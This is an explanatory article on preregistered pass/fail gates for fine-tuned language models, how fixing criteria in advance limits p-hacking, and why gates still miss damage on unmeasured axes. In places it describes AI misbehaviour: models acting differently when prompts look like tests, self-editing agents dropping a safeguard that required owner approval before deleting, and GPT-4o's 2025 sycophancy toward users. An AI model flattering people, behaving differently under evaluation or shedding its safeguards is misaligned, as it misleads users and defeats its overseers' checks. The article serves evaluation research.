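# Preregistered evaluation gates for fine-tuned models, and what they miss

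## What a preregistered evaluation gate is

A preregistered evaluation gate is a set of pass/fail criteria that developers or researchers write down before they see any results, and that a model must meet before they release it or accept a claim about it. The idea of a gate comes from software delivery, where a quality gate is a checkpoint between a finished build and its release. Preregistration comes from medicine and, later, psychology, where researchers record what they will test and what will count as success before they collect data. The two work well together after fine-tuning, when evaluators can compare the new version of a model with the old one.

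### Fine-tuning and scores

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. The model before this training is called the base model, even if it has already been through other rounds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, such as a company's past replies to customers. Preference-based fine-tuning uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and makes answers like the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model rewards them, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. Low-rank adapters reduce the compute needed for any of these methods by keeping the base model's weights fixed and training only some small matrices added alongside them. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively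 Licensed Open Model*, used such adapters to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of randomized trials and decide whether a treatment had significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or neither.

Evaluators mostly run benchmarks to find out what training did. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST describes automated benchmarks as most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

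Because free-form answers have no answer key, evaluators often have another language model grade them against a rubric, a method known as model-as-judge. Evaluators should check these grades against human judgement on a representative sample, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document for outside evaluators. A judge's grades can also differ from the results of other checks for good reasons. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, compared a judge's verdicts with those of a release gate on 60 cases and found agreement of κ = 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the mismatch came from slow responses and routing errors, which are not visible in the text of a reply. The judge also detected poor content that the gate's structural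 checks had missed.

### The parts of a gate

Whoever writes a gate must decide exactly what to test (the artifact), what to compare it with, which axes matter, how to measure each one and on what sample, what number separates a pass from a fail, how to combine the results, and what happens after each verdict. An axis is one respect in which a model can get better or worse, such as doing arithmetic or refusing harmful requests. A regression is a loss on some axis relative to the base model.

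Li's gate and Maiorano's fill in these parts quite differently.

| Part | Li | Maiorano |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The average of three fine-tuning runs, frozen before testing | Each new build of a marketing assistant made of several cooperating agents |
| Comparison | A baseline that gives every question the same class frequencies; Gemma 4 31B-it, a larger general model with no training on the task | None: fixed targets |
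| Axes | Calibration (do stated probabilities match how often the answers are right?), probability placed on the right answer, accuracy | Task success, memory across turns, speed, safety, citation of sources |
| Metric and sample | Expected calibration error, log loss and macro-F1 (an accuracy measure averaged over the three classes), on 1,218 prompts from 333 articles | Pass rates, plus the 95th-percentile response time, on a question bank that grew from 59 to 133 scenarios |
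| Thresholds | Calibration error at most 0.05; log loss below each comparison's, with the 95% interval of the difference wholly below zero; macro-F1 no lower than Gemma's | At least 80%, at least 90%, under 15 seconds, at least 95%, at least 80% |
| Combining rule | All four criteria | All five dimensions |
| Consequence | The paper may or may not claim success | Promote, hold for manual review, or roll back |

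Li's model met all four criteria, with a calibration error of 0.017 and a macro-F1 of 0.925 against Gemma's 0.867. Neither comparison model is the base model, so the gate tests whether the new model reads trials well but cannot detect anything the model lost in fine-tuning. This is a sensible choice for a classifier that only ever gives one of three answers, but it would be a large omission for a general assistant.

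People most easily forget to write the consequence. Maiorano's gate sends a narrow miss to the engineers for manual triage and rejects a build outright if any dimension drops below 70% of its target, which for citation of sources means below 56%. In research, the consequence is often whether the researchers may publish a particular claim. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a protocol in which researchers write a claim template for each possible outcome, including failures, before the measurement.

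The second kind of gate judges a claim rather than a model. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, built one for the claim that a fine-tuning recipe shrinks an "installed gap", the difference between how a model behaves when a prompt looks like a test and how it behaves in ordinary use. The claim must pass four checks: resampling of the test questions, fresh subjects, whether the weights changed in the way the claimed mechanism implies, and transfer to another task. A skipped check blocks a full pass, as a failed one does. None of the 46 model-and-recipe combinations they audited passed all four. The card also reports any loss of accuracy in ordinary use, but this isn't one of the criteria. With the recipe that came closest to passing, accuracy fell by 11.9 points, while the gap shrank by 5.2 points on fresh questions. The recipe failed for other reasons, but the accuracy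 loss alone could not have failed it. Konrad and colleagues let users add a minimum accuracy requirement, and many users would benefit from adding one.

### What a gate is not

A benchmark report records scores and test conditions. *Evaluation Cards*, for instance, offers a common reporting format and a monitoring tool that covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Even an excellent report may not settle whether a model should be released. A leaderboard ranks models, but the first-place model may be unfit for a job that the tenth-place model can do well enough.

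Monitoring dashboards are more like gates, since they also track a particular product, but they mostly do so after its release. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, separates the release gate, which blocks deployment when a critical requirement fails or regresses, from the runtime monitor, which detects drift, incidents and cost spikes later. In Liang's example, a company wants an assistant for employees' policy questions that passes fewer cases to human staff. A candidate that achieves this but makes more unsupported citations fails the gate. A dashboard would show the two measures moving in different directions, and someone would have to decide how to interpret them. Liang also wants a written justification for any change to a threshold, because such a change can matter as much as a change to the model. The proposal is conceptual,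 and Liang leaves for future work whether teams that follow it ship fewer defects.

### Acceptance criteria and kill criteria

A preregistered plan can include acceptance criteria, which a finished result must meet, and kill criteria, which stop a project early. *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers*, a blog tutorial, gives a sample plan with both for compressing a model's weights. To be accepted, the method must bring average error below 0.85 times the baseline's, among other conditions. The kill criterion ends the experiment immediately if any single combination of layer and weight type has a higher error than the baseline. A method with an average error of 0.80 times the baseline's would therefore meet the acceptance threshold for error, but the experiment would still end if one combination came out at 1.02. The tutorial also describes a real project in which results that looked marginal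 on 4 layers became far worse on 16, and a rule written beforehand ended the project.

An acceptance gate can serve a similar purpose between two stages. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 rules for stopping a reasoning model early once its interim answers agree. They had fixed three gates in advance, each requiring a saving in computation and limiting the loss of accuracy. No rule passed any of the gates on the data reserved for selecting a rule, so none went forward as a candidate.

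### What preregistration freezes, when, and who can check

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, defines preregistration as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before data collection. Her template covers the exact model version, the sampling settings, the prompts word for word, the primary measure, the statistical test and the decision rule. It also covers how to treat refused or malformed answers. Where a model acts as judge, it includes the judge's version and prompt, because a new judge can change a score even when the model under test has not changed. The template also records how many prompts and models the researchers tried during piloting, since they may have picked one prompt over fourteen others because it gave the hoped-for result. Plans may have stages, provided the researchers write the rule for each branch beforehand.

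The record must exist before the results it governs, but not necessarily before anything is known about the test set, as Li's dates show. Li registered four criteria on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry, on 1 October 2026, before any model had made a prediction on the test set. The criteria were for an earlier model trained on all the available articles. An amendment fifteen hours later applied the same criteria to the model that Li meant to release. Li froze that model the next day and only then began testing it. By then Li had seen the earlier model's results on the same test questions, and three choices, all disclosed in the amendment, drew on them: not to pass uncertain questions on to a larger model, not to switch to a larger base model, and what effect size to start from when calculating the smallest improvement the test could detect.

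How much an outsider can check depends on where the record is kept. If the file is private, readers have to take the author's word for what it says. The blog tutorial adds a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a character, and a script that stops the experiment from running if the file no longer matches the hash. This catches careless edits. But the hash is stored in the same file, so an author could lower a threshold, lock the file again and leave no trace. A hash becomes evidence for other people once a dated copy is kept somewhere the author can't change it. Publishing the frozen file also helps. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) comes with its plan and a log of departures from it, including the use of 287 test requests instead of 300.

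With a public registry, a third party holds the plan and a record of its date. Li's registration and the one behind *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) were both placed on OSF under embargo, which fixes the plan immediately but keeps readers from seeing it until the embargo ends. The most demanding form is the registered report, in which peer reviewers assess the plan and a journal may accept the study in principle before there are any results. PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* describes this range. A registry makes it possible to compare a study with its plan, but someone still has to do it. The same post reports that Aline Claesen and colleagues examined the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* and found that only 3 had either kept to their plans or reported every departure.

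### An invented example

In this invented example, a company fine-tunes a language model into a support assistant that sorts customers' tickets and drafts replies. Before training, the company registers three criteria and a rule that it will ship the assistant only if it meets all of them. Accuracy on a set of test tickets must be at least 5 points higher than the base model's. The score on a general-knowledge benchmark may fall by at most 2 points. The assistant must also refuse at least 98% of a set of harmful requests.

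| Axis | Registered criterion | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket accuracy | Up at least 5 points | 71% | 79% | Pass |
| General knowledge | Down at most 2 points | 64.0% | 63.4% | Pass, on the point estimate |
| Refusal of harmful requests | At least 98% | 98.6% | 98.4% | Pass |
| Agreement with a user's false statement | None | 12% | 31% | None |

"On the point estimate" means the company compared the two measured scores directly, without allowing for chance in which questions the benchmark contained.

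The assistant ships, although the rate at which it agrees with customers' false statements, such as that a two-year warranty lasts five, has risen from 12% to 31%. Nobody had registered a criterion for that rate. Everyone at the company acted honestly. They registered their criteria in time, did not change them, and applied them correctly to the results.

### Three ways a gate can fail

The support assistant passed because the gate lacked the relevant criterion. Maiorano's study gives a real example of how much one criterion can matter. Two of its 38 evaluation runs exposed builds bad enough to roll back. When Maiorano removed the citation criterion and recomputed the verdicts, the gate promoted both builds.

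A gate can also include an axis but measure it too coarsely. Suppose the assistant's true loss of general knowledge is 3 points, which is over the limit. A small benchmark could still show a loss of only 0.6 points, and the company would record a pass.

The score may also fail to track the property it stands for. If the refusal test counts every reply that contains an apology as a refusal, then 98.4% is the rate of apologies, and some of those replies may go on to give the harmful instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that once evaluators decide to automate the marking, they tend to drift towards whatever a machine can mark. More test questions would help with the general-knowledge score, but they would only make the count of apologies more precise and would not fix the false warranty.

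## What fixing the criteria in advance protects against

An evaluator can choose how to judge a model's scores after seeing them. Suppose the support assistant in the invented example had gained only 3 points in ticket accuracy, when the company wanted 5. Without a registered plan, the company could turn this into a pass in several ways.

| Choice left open | What the company could do after seeing the 3 points |
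|---|---|
| Metric | Count a ticket as correct if the right category is among the assistant's top two guesses |
| Subset | Leave out billing tickets, on which the assistant did badly |
| Threshold | Decide that 3 points is a worthwhile gain |
| Prompt | Reword the instructions until the score rises |
| Seed | Repeat the test with different random seeds and report the best run |
| Stopping point | Keep adding test tickets and stop when the gain reaches 5 |

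An employee could defend most of these changes and sincerely believe that they improve the test. But people tend to look for such improvements after a bad result and rarely after a good one.

Suppose the new assistant is no better than the old one, but any single test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement anyway. If the company runs ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty tests, it is 64%. Ten prompts tried on the same tickets aren't independent, because a ticket that is easy under one prompt is often easy under another, so the real figure usually lies between 5% and 40%. If the company instead tests after each of ten equal batches of tickets and stops at the first pass, the chance of a false pass is a bit under 20%.

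A preregistered plan can declare ten tests and make each one stricter to compensate. If each test has a false-pass rate of 0.5%, the chance of any false pass returns to about 5%. A reader who hears about only one of the ten tests can't correct for the other nine.

Language models make this kind of searching easier because, as Vaccaro points out, another run takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas a psychologist has to recruit and pay more people. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an earlier number, varying the model family, the system prompt, the treatment of outliers and other details. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, so a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion.

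The choice of metric can change which of two conditions looks worse. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) examines how often language models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. For one small model, plain disagreement did more damage than an emotional appeal when only switches to a wrong answer were counted (an odds ratio of 0.41). When replies that committed to no answer were also counted, the emotional appeal looked more damaging (1.47), although that difference could be chance. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers also changed roughly one verdict in ten.

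Psychology has a longer record with these problems. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies now tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as expected if preregistration removes some false positives. Researchers who preregister may be more careful in other ways too, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to preregistration.

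### Committing before the model exists

Preregistration normally relies on the data not existing yet. With a released language model, anyone can run the whole experiment privately, find a version that works and then register it. This is a form of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the experiment along with a rule for which future models qualify, then running it on the first qualifying model to come out.

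Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-written. The true share of AI reviews should be 0%, because chatbots were not yet widely available. In the other, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time. The team used 11 configurations with different prompts, batching and sampling settings. A configuration counted as a hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

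They ran the configurations on 14 models released before they registered the study on 25 March 2026 and on six released afterwards. Across the whole sequence, 17 of the 23 hacks in the review task failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 in the diary task. The confirmatory test used Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after registration. Seven hacks had worked on its predecessor, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 came out too late to be on the registration's list of earlier models, but including it did not inflate the failure rate. According to their published scores, the team would have had five hacks to test if they had started from GPT 5.3 instead, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

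Many of the diary hacks may have been luck. In a set of 100 coin flips, the second day would be picked at least 53 times about 31% of the time. In the published scores, 44 of the 184 valid diary results (24%) reached the threshold. After a hack, the same configuration reached it again on the next model in 12 of 44 cases (27%), so a hack on one model predicted almost nothing about the next. Review hacks were more persistent, with 6 of 23 (26%) carrying over, compared with 12% of all review results reaching the threshold. Whether a hack came from luck or from a quirk of one model hardly matters for controlling errors, because the researcher now gets one new attempt instead of a pick from many.

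The protection is partial, since about a quarter of the hacks still worked. When Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who registered either the highest-scoring configuration or the one that had worked most often before, at least 60% of the hacks still failed. When they planted real differences in the diary data, tests on the next model detected them about as often as repeat tests on the same model. Researchers have to wait, however, and the wait averaged 14.5 days over the period studied.

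A team that fine-tunes its own model can get similar protection without waiting for anyone by fixing its gate before training, when there is no finished model to try prompts or thresholds on. The protection weakens if the team retrains after each failure and applies the same gate to every new version, since each version is another chance of a false pass.

### Gates that held, and a plan that changed

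Criteria fixed in advance are only useful if people accept the results. Xining Xun repeatedly accepted them in *Located but Not Releasable*, a study of a very small transformer (25.7 million parameters) that seems to contain information about cause and effect without using it in its answers. Xun wanted to make the model use this information, and hashed the criteria and claim templates beforehand. The first three gates all failed. One required at least 25 of 50 test problems to be measurable, but only 11 were. Another required a similarity of 0.7 between two sets of internal representations, but it was below 0.07. The third tested whether a detector would work on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and on the worst of them it did worse than chance. Xun reported all three failures and redesigned the next stage around them.

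The redesigned system then failed three of its five criteria. A diagnostic count outside those criteria showed that the detector meant to switch the intervention on had not fired in any of the 2,400 cases that needed it, so the intervention had never run. Xun had at first logged that the intervention disturbed the model without helping it. Xun corrected the log and registered an amendment before collecting more data. The amended version also failed, and Xun did not start the follow-up experiment, which the plan ruled out in that case.

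The early-stopping study by Mo and colleagues shows how much a fixed gate can rule out. On the training problems, 478 of the 3,520 rules passed the most conservative gate, so a team with only one set of problems could have announced a success. But no rule passed on the problems reserved for selection, and the researchers reported that result.

The plan also fixed the method of averaging, giving equal weight to every combination of model, benchmark and seed. With this weighting, no rule within the 1-point limit on lost accuracy saved more than 0.2% of the computation, and the plan required 10%. When every problem had equal weight instead, the best saving rose to 9.1%. A team free to change the averaging and then lower the threshold to 9% could have claimed a pass after two adjustments that each sound reasonable. The gates may have been possible to pass, since the main text reports that a different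 kind of stopping rule passed all three, but an appendix lists the conservative gate as empty for that rule too.

A gate can also stop fine-tuning before it starts. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built a system around a 7-billion-parameter model that answers business questions from a database. The plan allowed fine-tuning only with at least 100 verified examples of recurring errors that better prompts or retrieval had not solved. Lee traced the system's 33 failures on the development tasks and found that 21 came from bugs in the surrounding software, which left 12 that training could address. Lee had also written down what would reverse the decision not to fine-tune, including finding more than 100 model errors once the bugs were fixed. There were 20 after the fixes, so Lee did not fine-tune the model and described the benefit of doing so as "untested by design". The threshold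 was demanding, because the 240 development tasks produced only 33 failures and could not have supplied 100 examples even if the model had caused them all.

Aamir and Bin Adil list six deviations from their plan. One concerned a check that two programs for running the models gave equivalent results, which had to succeed before the main experiment could start. When the check failed, they dropped this requirement and instead required both sides of any causal comparison to use the same program. This deals with the problem the check exposed, so the change was probably a good one. It is also the kind of change that preregistration is supposed to make difficult, and readers can judge it only because the paper discloses it.

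Aamir and Bin Adil also kept a criterion that turned out to be badly designed. They searched hundreds of attention heads, small components of a model, for a signal that the model was about to give in. In one model the best head scored 0.840, above the 0.821 needed to rule out luck across all the heads. It still failed because it fell below a separate threshold for that head of 0.924, which was calculated with an unsuitable approximation. They reported the failure as the main result and gave the more favourable reading beside it.

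Vaccaro wants conferences, journals and funding agencies to make preregistration standard for experiments with AI agents. Falsify's *PRML*, a project seeking a grant, aims to make the records easier to trust. It would hash nine details of an evaluation and have an independent authority timestamp the result. Falsify acknowledges in the tool's documentation that the timestamp shows the criteria existed by a certain date but cannot show that the run came later. A single timestamp also doesn't reveal how many other plans the evaluator has recorded, so someone could timestamp ten plans and publish only the one that passed, which would bring back the 40% chance of a false pass.

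### Whether the prediction itself counts as evidence

Suppose two evaluators reach the same conclusion from the same data, but one predicted it and the other noticed it afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether the prediction makes the conclusion better supported. Predictivists think it does, because they give more weight to evidence that someone predicted than to evidence that someone fitted a hypothesis to. Choi (2024), in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, argues that this view justifies preregistration and that different kinds of predictivist have different reasons to support it. Strong predictivists think prediction has value of its own, while weaker ones treat it as a sign of something else, such as that nobody shaped the hypothesis around the data. Choi thinks that supporters of preregistration often commit themselves to the stronger versions without saying so. *The Preregistration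 Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017), the best-known defence, rests on separating prediction from "postdiction", or explanation after the fact.

In the error-statistical approach, associated with the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a test of a claim is severe if it would probably have exposed the claim had it been false. Ten undisclosed attempts make a test less severe, because one of them might well have succeeded even if the claim were false. *The value of preregistration for psychological science* uses this approach to argue that preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was. On this view preregistration has a logical purpose as well as a social one, a point also made in Error Statistics' *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026).

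Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, disagrees on two grounds. Rubin argues that in Karl Popper's philosophy of science, severity depends on the theory and on background knowledge, so the researcher's plans make no difference to it. In Mayo's approach, preregistration can help, but only if researchers follow the plan. If they are free to depart from it in response to the data, nobody can work out how often the procedure would go wrong. The check that Aamir and Bin Adil dropped is an example, because no formula gives the error rate of a study in which researchers may replace a condition after it fails. Having a plan is still useful, though, because researchers can disclose their departures from it, and readers then know where to look.

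On the web page *Preregistration criticisms*, Rubin favours more open data and materials over preregistration, which would let other people analyse results in ways nobody planned. Rubin accepts that a dated plan may be useful where data and materials stay closed. Many companies keep their models and test results private, so this exception applies to many release gates.

A company can use a gate without settling the dispute over predictivism. If it applies the same gate to build after build, it needs to know how often the gate would pass a bad build. Undisclosed retries raise that rate whether or not predictivism is true.

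### Why an incomplete list stays incomplete

Preregistration can't repair an incomplete gate, because it constrains the choices that people would otherwise make after seeing the data. People choose the list of axes before seeing the data, so preregistration doesn't add an axis they left out.

The idea of severity makes this more precise. Suppose damage on an unlisted axis has no effect on any of the listed scores. Then

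P(pass | unlisted axis damaged) = P(pass | unlisted axis intact).

The support assistant would have passed whether it agreed with 12%, 31% or 90% of customers' false statements, so its pass was no evidence about that axis, however well the company had tested the others. The gate may catch damage on an unlisted axis, but only if that damage also happens to lower a listed score.

Freezing an evaluation plan stops a team from quietly removing an axis on which the model did badly. It doesn't help the team think of an axis it left out. Writing the plan may remind the team of an axis it would have forgotten, and the reviewers of a registered report may notice an omission, but in both cases someone still has to think of the missing axis.

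A more worrying possibility is that preregistration makes omissions worse. A registered pass may carry more authority than an informal one, and a team that has promised not to change its criteria may hesitate to add new ones. The evidence for this is mostly by analogy. Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* argues that debate about preregistration distracts psychologists from the weakness of their theories, and that in practice work on one problem crowds out work on the other. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder but argues that it leaves scientists' incentives unchanged. A company that profits from a release has a similar incentive to list the axes on which it expects to do well, and doing so breaks no rule of preregistration.

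Lee's paper is a small example of how passing a preregistered test can give a claim authority. Under the registered analysis, Lee could claim that the 7-billion-parameter system "outperforms" a directly prompted model more than four times its size, by 24 points. When Lee accounted for many test questions coming from the same templates, the uncertainty interval for that lead included zero. Lee reports this in the abstract, but the title still includes "Outperforms".

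The usual reply is that researchers may run any unregistered analysis, provided they label it. In Vaccaro's template, they declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. Several of the studies above show that this can work. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed late that many replies they had counted as abandoned answers were really objections to the user's wording. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. They kept the registered prompts unchanged, added a second round of marking and found that such objections made up between 50% and 99% of the supposed abandonments, depending on the model.

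Rubin's post *Preregistration, Severity, and Deviations* (2024) raises a difficulty for this reply, because the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research seems to have no formal definition. A gate can use a cruder label, planned or unplanned, which anyone with the dated plan can check.

Labelling extra analyses as unregistered works better for papers than for release gates. A reader can weigh a labelled analysis against the main result, but a gate that counts only registered criteria will still pass a model when an extra analysis finds serious damage. Letting every late finding block the release would cause the opposite error of failing undamaged models. If someone checks 40 further axes on an undamaged model, and each check is independent with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. A gate therefore needs a rule, also written in advance,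 for confirming a late finding on fresh data and deciding whether it can block the release.

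## How a model that got worse can pass every criterion

A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so fine-tuning them to improve its answers to the training examples also changes its answers to unrelated prompts. Low-rank adapters don't prevent this, because the matrices they add are also used for every answer. Some of these side effects are improvements, some are damage, and many are too small to matter. A gate measures only a few axes, so it misses damage confined to the others, as it did with the support assistant.

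That assistant could have come to agree with customers' false statements if the company trained it on past replies that customers had rated highly. Many of these replies begin by telling customers that they are right, because a member of staff had looked up the order and found that they were. The assistant learns to open with agreement but learns nothing about looking up the order, because the replies don't include that step.

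The company's tests could not detect the change. The general-knowledge benchmark has no customers insisting on a wrong answer, and the harmful requests have nothing to do with warranties. Some test tickets do come from customers who are wrong about their warranty, but the company marks only the category the assistant gives each ticket, and the correct category is the same whether or not the customer is right. The test logs may even have contained the assistant's false promises, in drafted replies that nobody marked. To measure an axis, an evaluation needs prompts that bring out the behaviour and a marking rule that counts it.

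### How often a damaged model passes

Suppose fine-tuning has damaged exactly one of 40 axes, each equally likely. The gate covers 6 of them and has an 80% chance of detecting damage on an axis it covers. The chance of catching the damage is 6/40 × 0.8, or 12%, so the gate passes the damaged model 88% of the time.

Making the six tests perfect would only lower the chance that the gate passes the damaged model to 85%. Adding equally imperfect tests for six more axes would lower it to 76%. If training had damaged three of the 40 axes instead of one, the original gate would still pass the model about 68% of the time.

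Passing this gate is only weak evidence that the model is undamaged. If the company estimated a 30% chance of damage on one axis beforehand, and an undamaged model always passes, then a pass lowers that estimate only to about 27%.

The 88% figure doesn't describe any real gate, though, because nobody can count the axes, and they aren't equally likely to get worse. "Agreement with false statements" could be one axis, part of a larger one called honesty, or a dozen smaller ones for warranties, prices, delivery dates and so on. Training on friendly replies is more likely to affect agreement than arithmetic, and a competent team will choose its criteria with that in mind.

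But the argument doesn't need a count. Let *c* be the probability that the damage, if there is any, falls somewhere the gate covers, and let *d* be the probability that the gate detects damage there. Then

P(pass | damaged) = 1 − *cd*.

In the example, *c* was 0.15 and *d* was 0.8. If the team chose its six axes well enough to raise *c* to 0.5, with *d* unchanged, the gate would still pass 60% of damaged models. To get that share below 10%, both *c* and *d* must be above 0.9. Adding questions to the existing tests can't bring it below 1 − *c*.

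Broad damage is less of a worry, because a model that has become worse at most things will probably do worse on something the gate measures, so *c* is high even for a short list. The calculation is most alarming for narrow damage, such as a new habit of agreeing with customers.

The hard part is estimating *c*, because it can't be estimated from the gate's own results. Past failures help, but they also bias the list of criteria. OpenAI, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), acknowledges that evaluators usually build tests with specific bad behaviours in mind and favour situations where those behaviours have already occurred. A new kind of bad behaviour needs a new evaluation, which no one can build without knowing what to measure. A team's *c* can therefore be high for the failures of its last five models but low for those of the next.

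### Choosing the best-scoring version

Developers usually have several versions of a model to choose from. They may save copies at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and release the one with the best score. Choosing by score can worsen harms that the score doesn't measure.

Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints, each with a measured gain and an unmeasured harm. Assume that across checkpoints the two are jointly normal with correlation *r*, which means that both follow bell curves and that average harm rises in a straight line with gain. The best of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A checkpoint whose gain is *g* standard deviations above average has, on average, a harm of *rg* standard deviations above average. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest gain therefore shifts the expected harm by

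1.87 × *r* standard deviations.

At *r* = 0.5, the shift is 0.93 standard deviations. If the support assistant's checkpoints agreed with false statements 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the expected rate for the best-scoring checkpoint would be about 31%. It would be worse than the average checkpoint in about 85% of cases. With 100 checkpoints the shift rises to 1.25, so the expected rate increases slowly as the number of checkpoints grows.

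The correlation *r* is positive when the same behaviour raises the score and causes the harm. Customers like agreement, so a team that picks checkpoints by customer ratings is partly selecting for it. If *r* is zero, selection doesn't change expected harm. If *r* is negative, selection reduces expected harm, which could happen if checkpoints that reproduce the warranty terms more accurately also correct customers more often.

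Real checkpoints from a single training run resemble each other, so 20 of them offer less choice than 20 independent draws, and they may differ little in harm. The team also can't find *r* without measuring the harm, and if it does that, it might as well add the measurement to the gate.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports a similar effect in AI agents that edit their own instructions. The model's weights stay fixed, and a gate keeps an edit only if the agent then does better on a batch of tasks. In one simulated job, the agent clears old cache and lock entries, and one of its safeguards requires it to ask the owner before deleting anything. The researchers made some owners fail to reply, so that this safeguard lowered the share of tasks the agent completed by about 15 percentage points. They then proposed deleting the agent's safeguards one at a time.

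The gate in this test counted completed tasks and required a statistically significant improvement. With 20 tasks in each batch, all six runs ended with the agent still protected against harmful deletions, but with 40 tasks, all six lost that protection. Removing the safeguard really did raise the score, and the larger batch made the gate precise enough to detect the increase. Using more test questions is normally good practice, but here it helped a harmful change pass the gate.

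A model that got worse can pass without anyone acting in bad faith. A company would be gaming its gate if it left agreeableness off the list because it suspected the assistant had become too agreeable, or if it trained the assistant on the refusal questions. But a gate that did measure agreement with false statements could also miss the damage by chance if its 100 statements happened to be easy, and a second sample would probably reveal it. An investigator who finds damage after a pass can run the same gate again on fresh questions. If the model now fails, the first pass was probably luck. If it keeps passing, the criteria probably don't cover the damage, and only other evidence, such as emails, can show whether someone left it out on purpose.

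### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

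OpenAI trains these updates with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Several reward signals push the model towards answers that are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, and OpenAI's weighting of these signals shapes how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

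One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

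Before the launch, the update went through several kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Power to block a launch | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | OpenAI doesn't describe them as blocking | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to use, judged by experienced staff | None of its own; the testers' doubts went into the launch decision | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
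| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Yes | Not reported, but presumably a pass |
| Hallucination and deception evaluations | False claims and misleading behaviour | Used more to track progress than to block | Not reported |
| Small A/B tests, in which some users get the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | OpenAI doesn't describe them as blocking | Users seemed to like it |

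For potentially frontier models, OpenAI also tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and has people attack the model to look for weaknesses. None of these launch checks measured sycophancy specifically.

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. As Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out, the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, explicitly included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". But OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy before a launch, and research under way on related issues such as emotional reliance had not become part of the launch process. The hands-on testers weren't specifically looking for sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

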